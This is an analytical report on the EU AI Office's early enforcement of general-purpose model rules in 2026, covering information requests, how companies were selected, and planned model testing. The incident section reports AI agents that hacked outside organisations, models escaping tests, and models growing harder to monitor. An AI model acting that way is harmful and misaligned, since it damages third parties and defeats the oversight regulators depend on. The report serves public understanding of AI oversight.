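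On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes. In serious cases, the Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

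The EU's AI Office began by requesting information from AI companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

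Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received it, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the office.

The companies in the second set attracted attention by staying silent, a selection rule that doesn't appear in any threshold. OSHA similarly added workplaces to its inspection list when they failed to answer its survey. The rule is easy to apply and removes one reason for a company to say as little as possible. However, it selects for missing paperwork, and a company whose paperwork is in order can still have a dangerous model.

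Governments have chosen many of the other systems in response to incidents. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The code of practice tells companies to manage risks during development, but it is voluntary. If the law applied only from release, the office would have little power over the kind of accident that prompted its investigation.

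In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Following up incidents is a sound use of scarce staff because a known failure is better evidence than a guess about an unknown one. But it favours harms that make the news. The victim of a break-in has technical staff and a reason to complain, while someone who loses a benefit because of bad advice may never find out why. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may bring in some of the less publicised cases.

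So far the office has relied heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, asks them to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing and test results, and to move from asking questions to evaluating models, imposing fines and removing models from the market where necessary. Checking the computing claims matters for selection because if a company reported 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually used 1.2 × 10^25, the model would fall below the threshold and nobody would have a reason to look at it again.

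None of these accounts describes the office carrying out a compulsory evaluation of a model, though it may be preparing to. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. When asked for details in September, the Commission would not discuss particular model versions.
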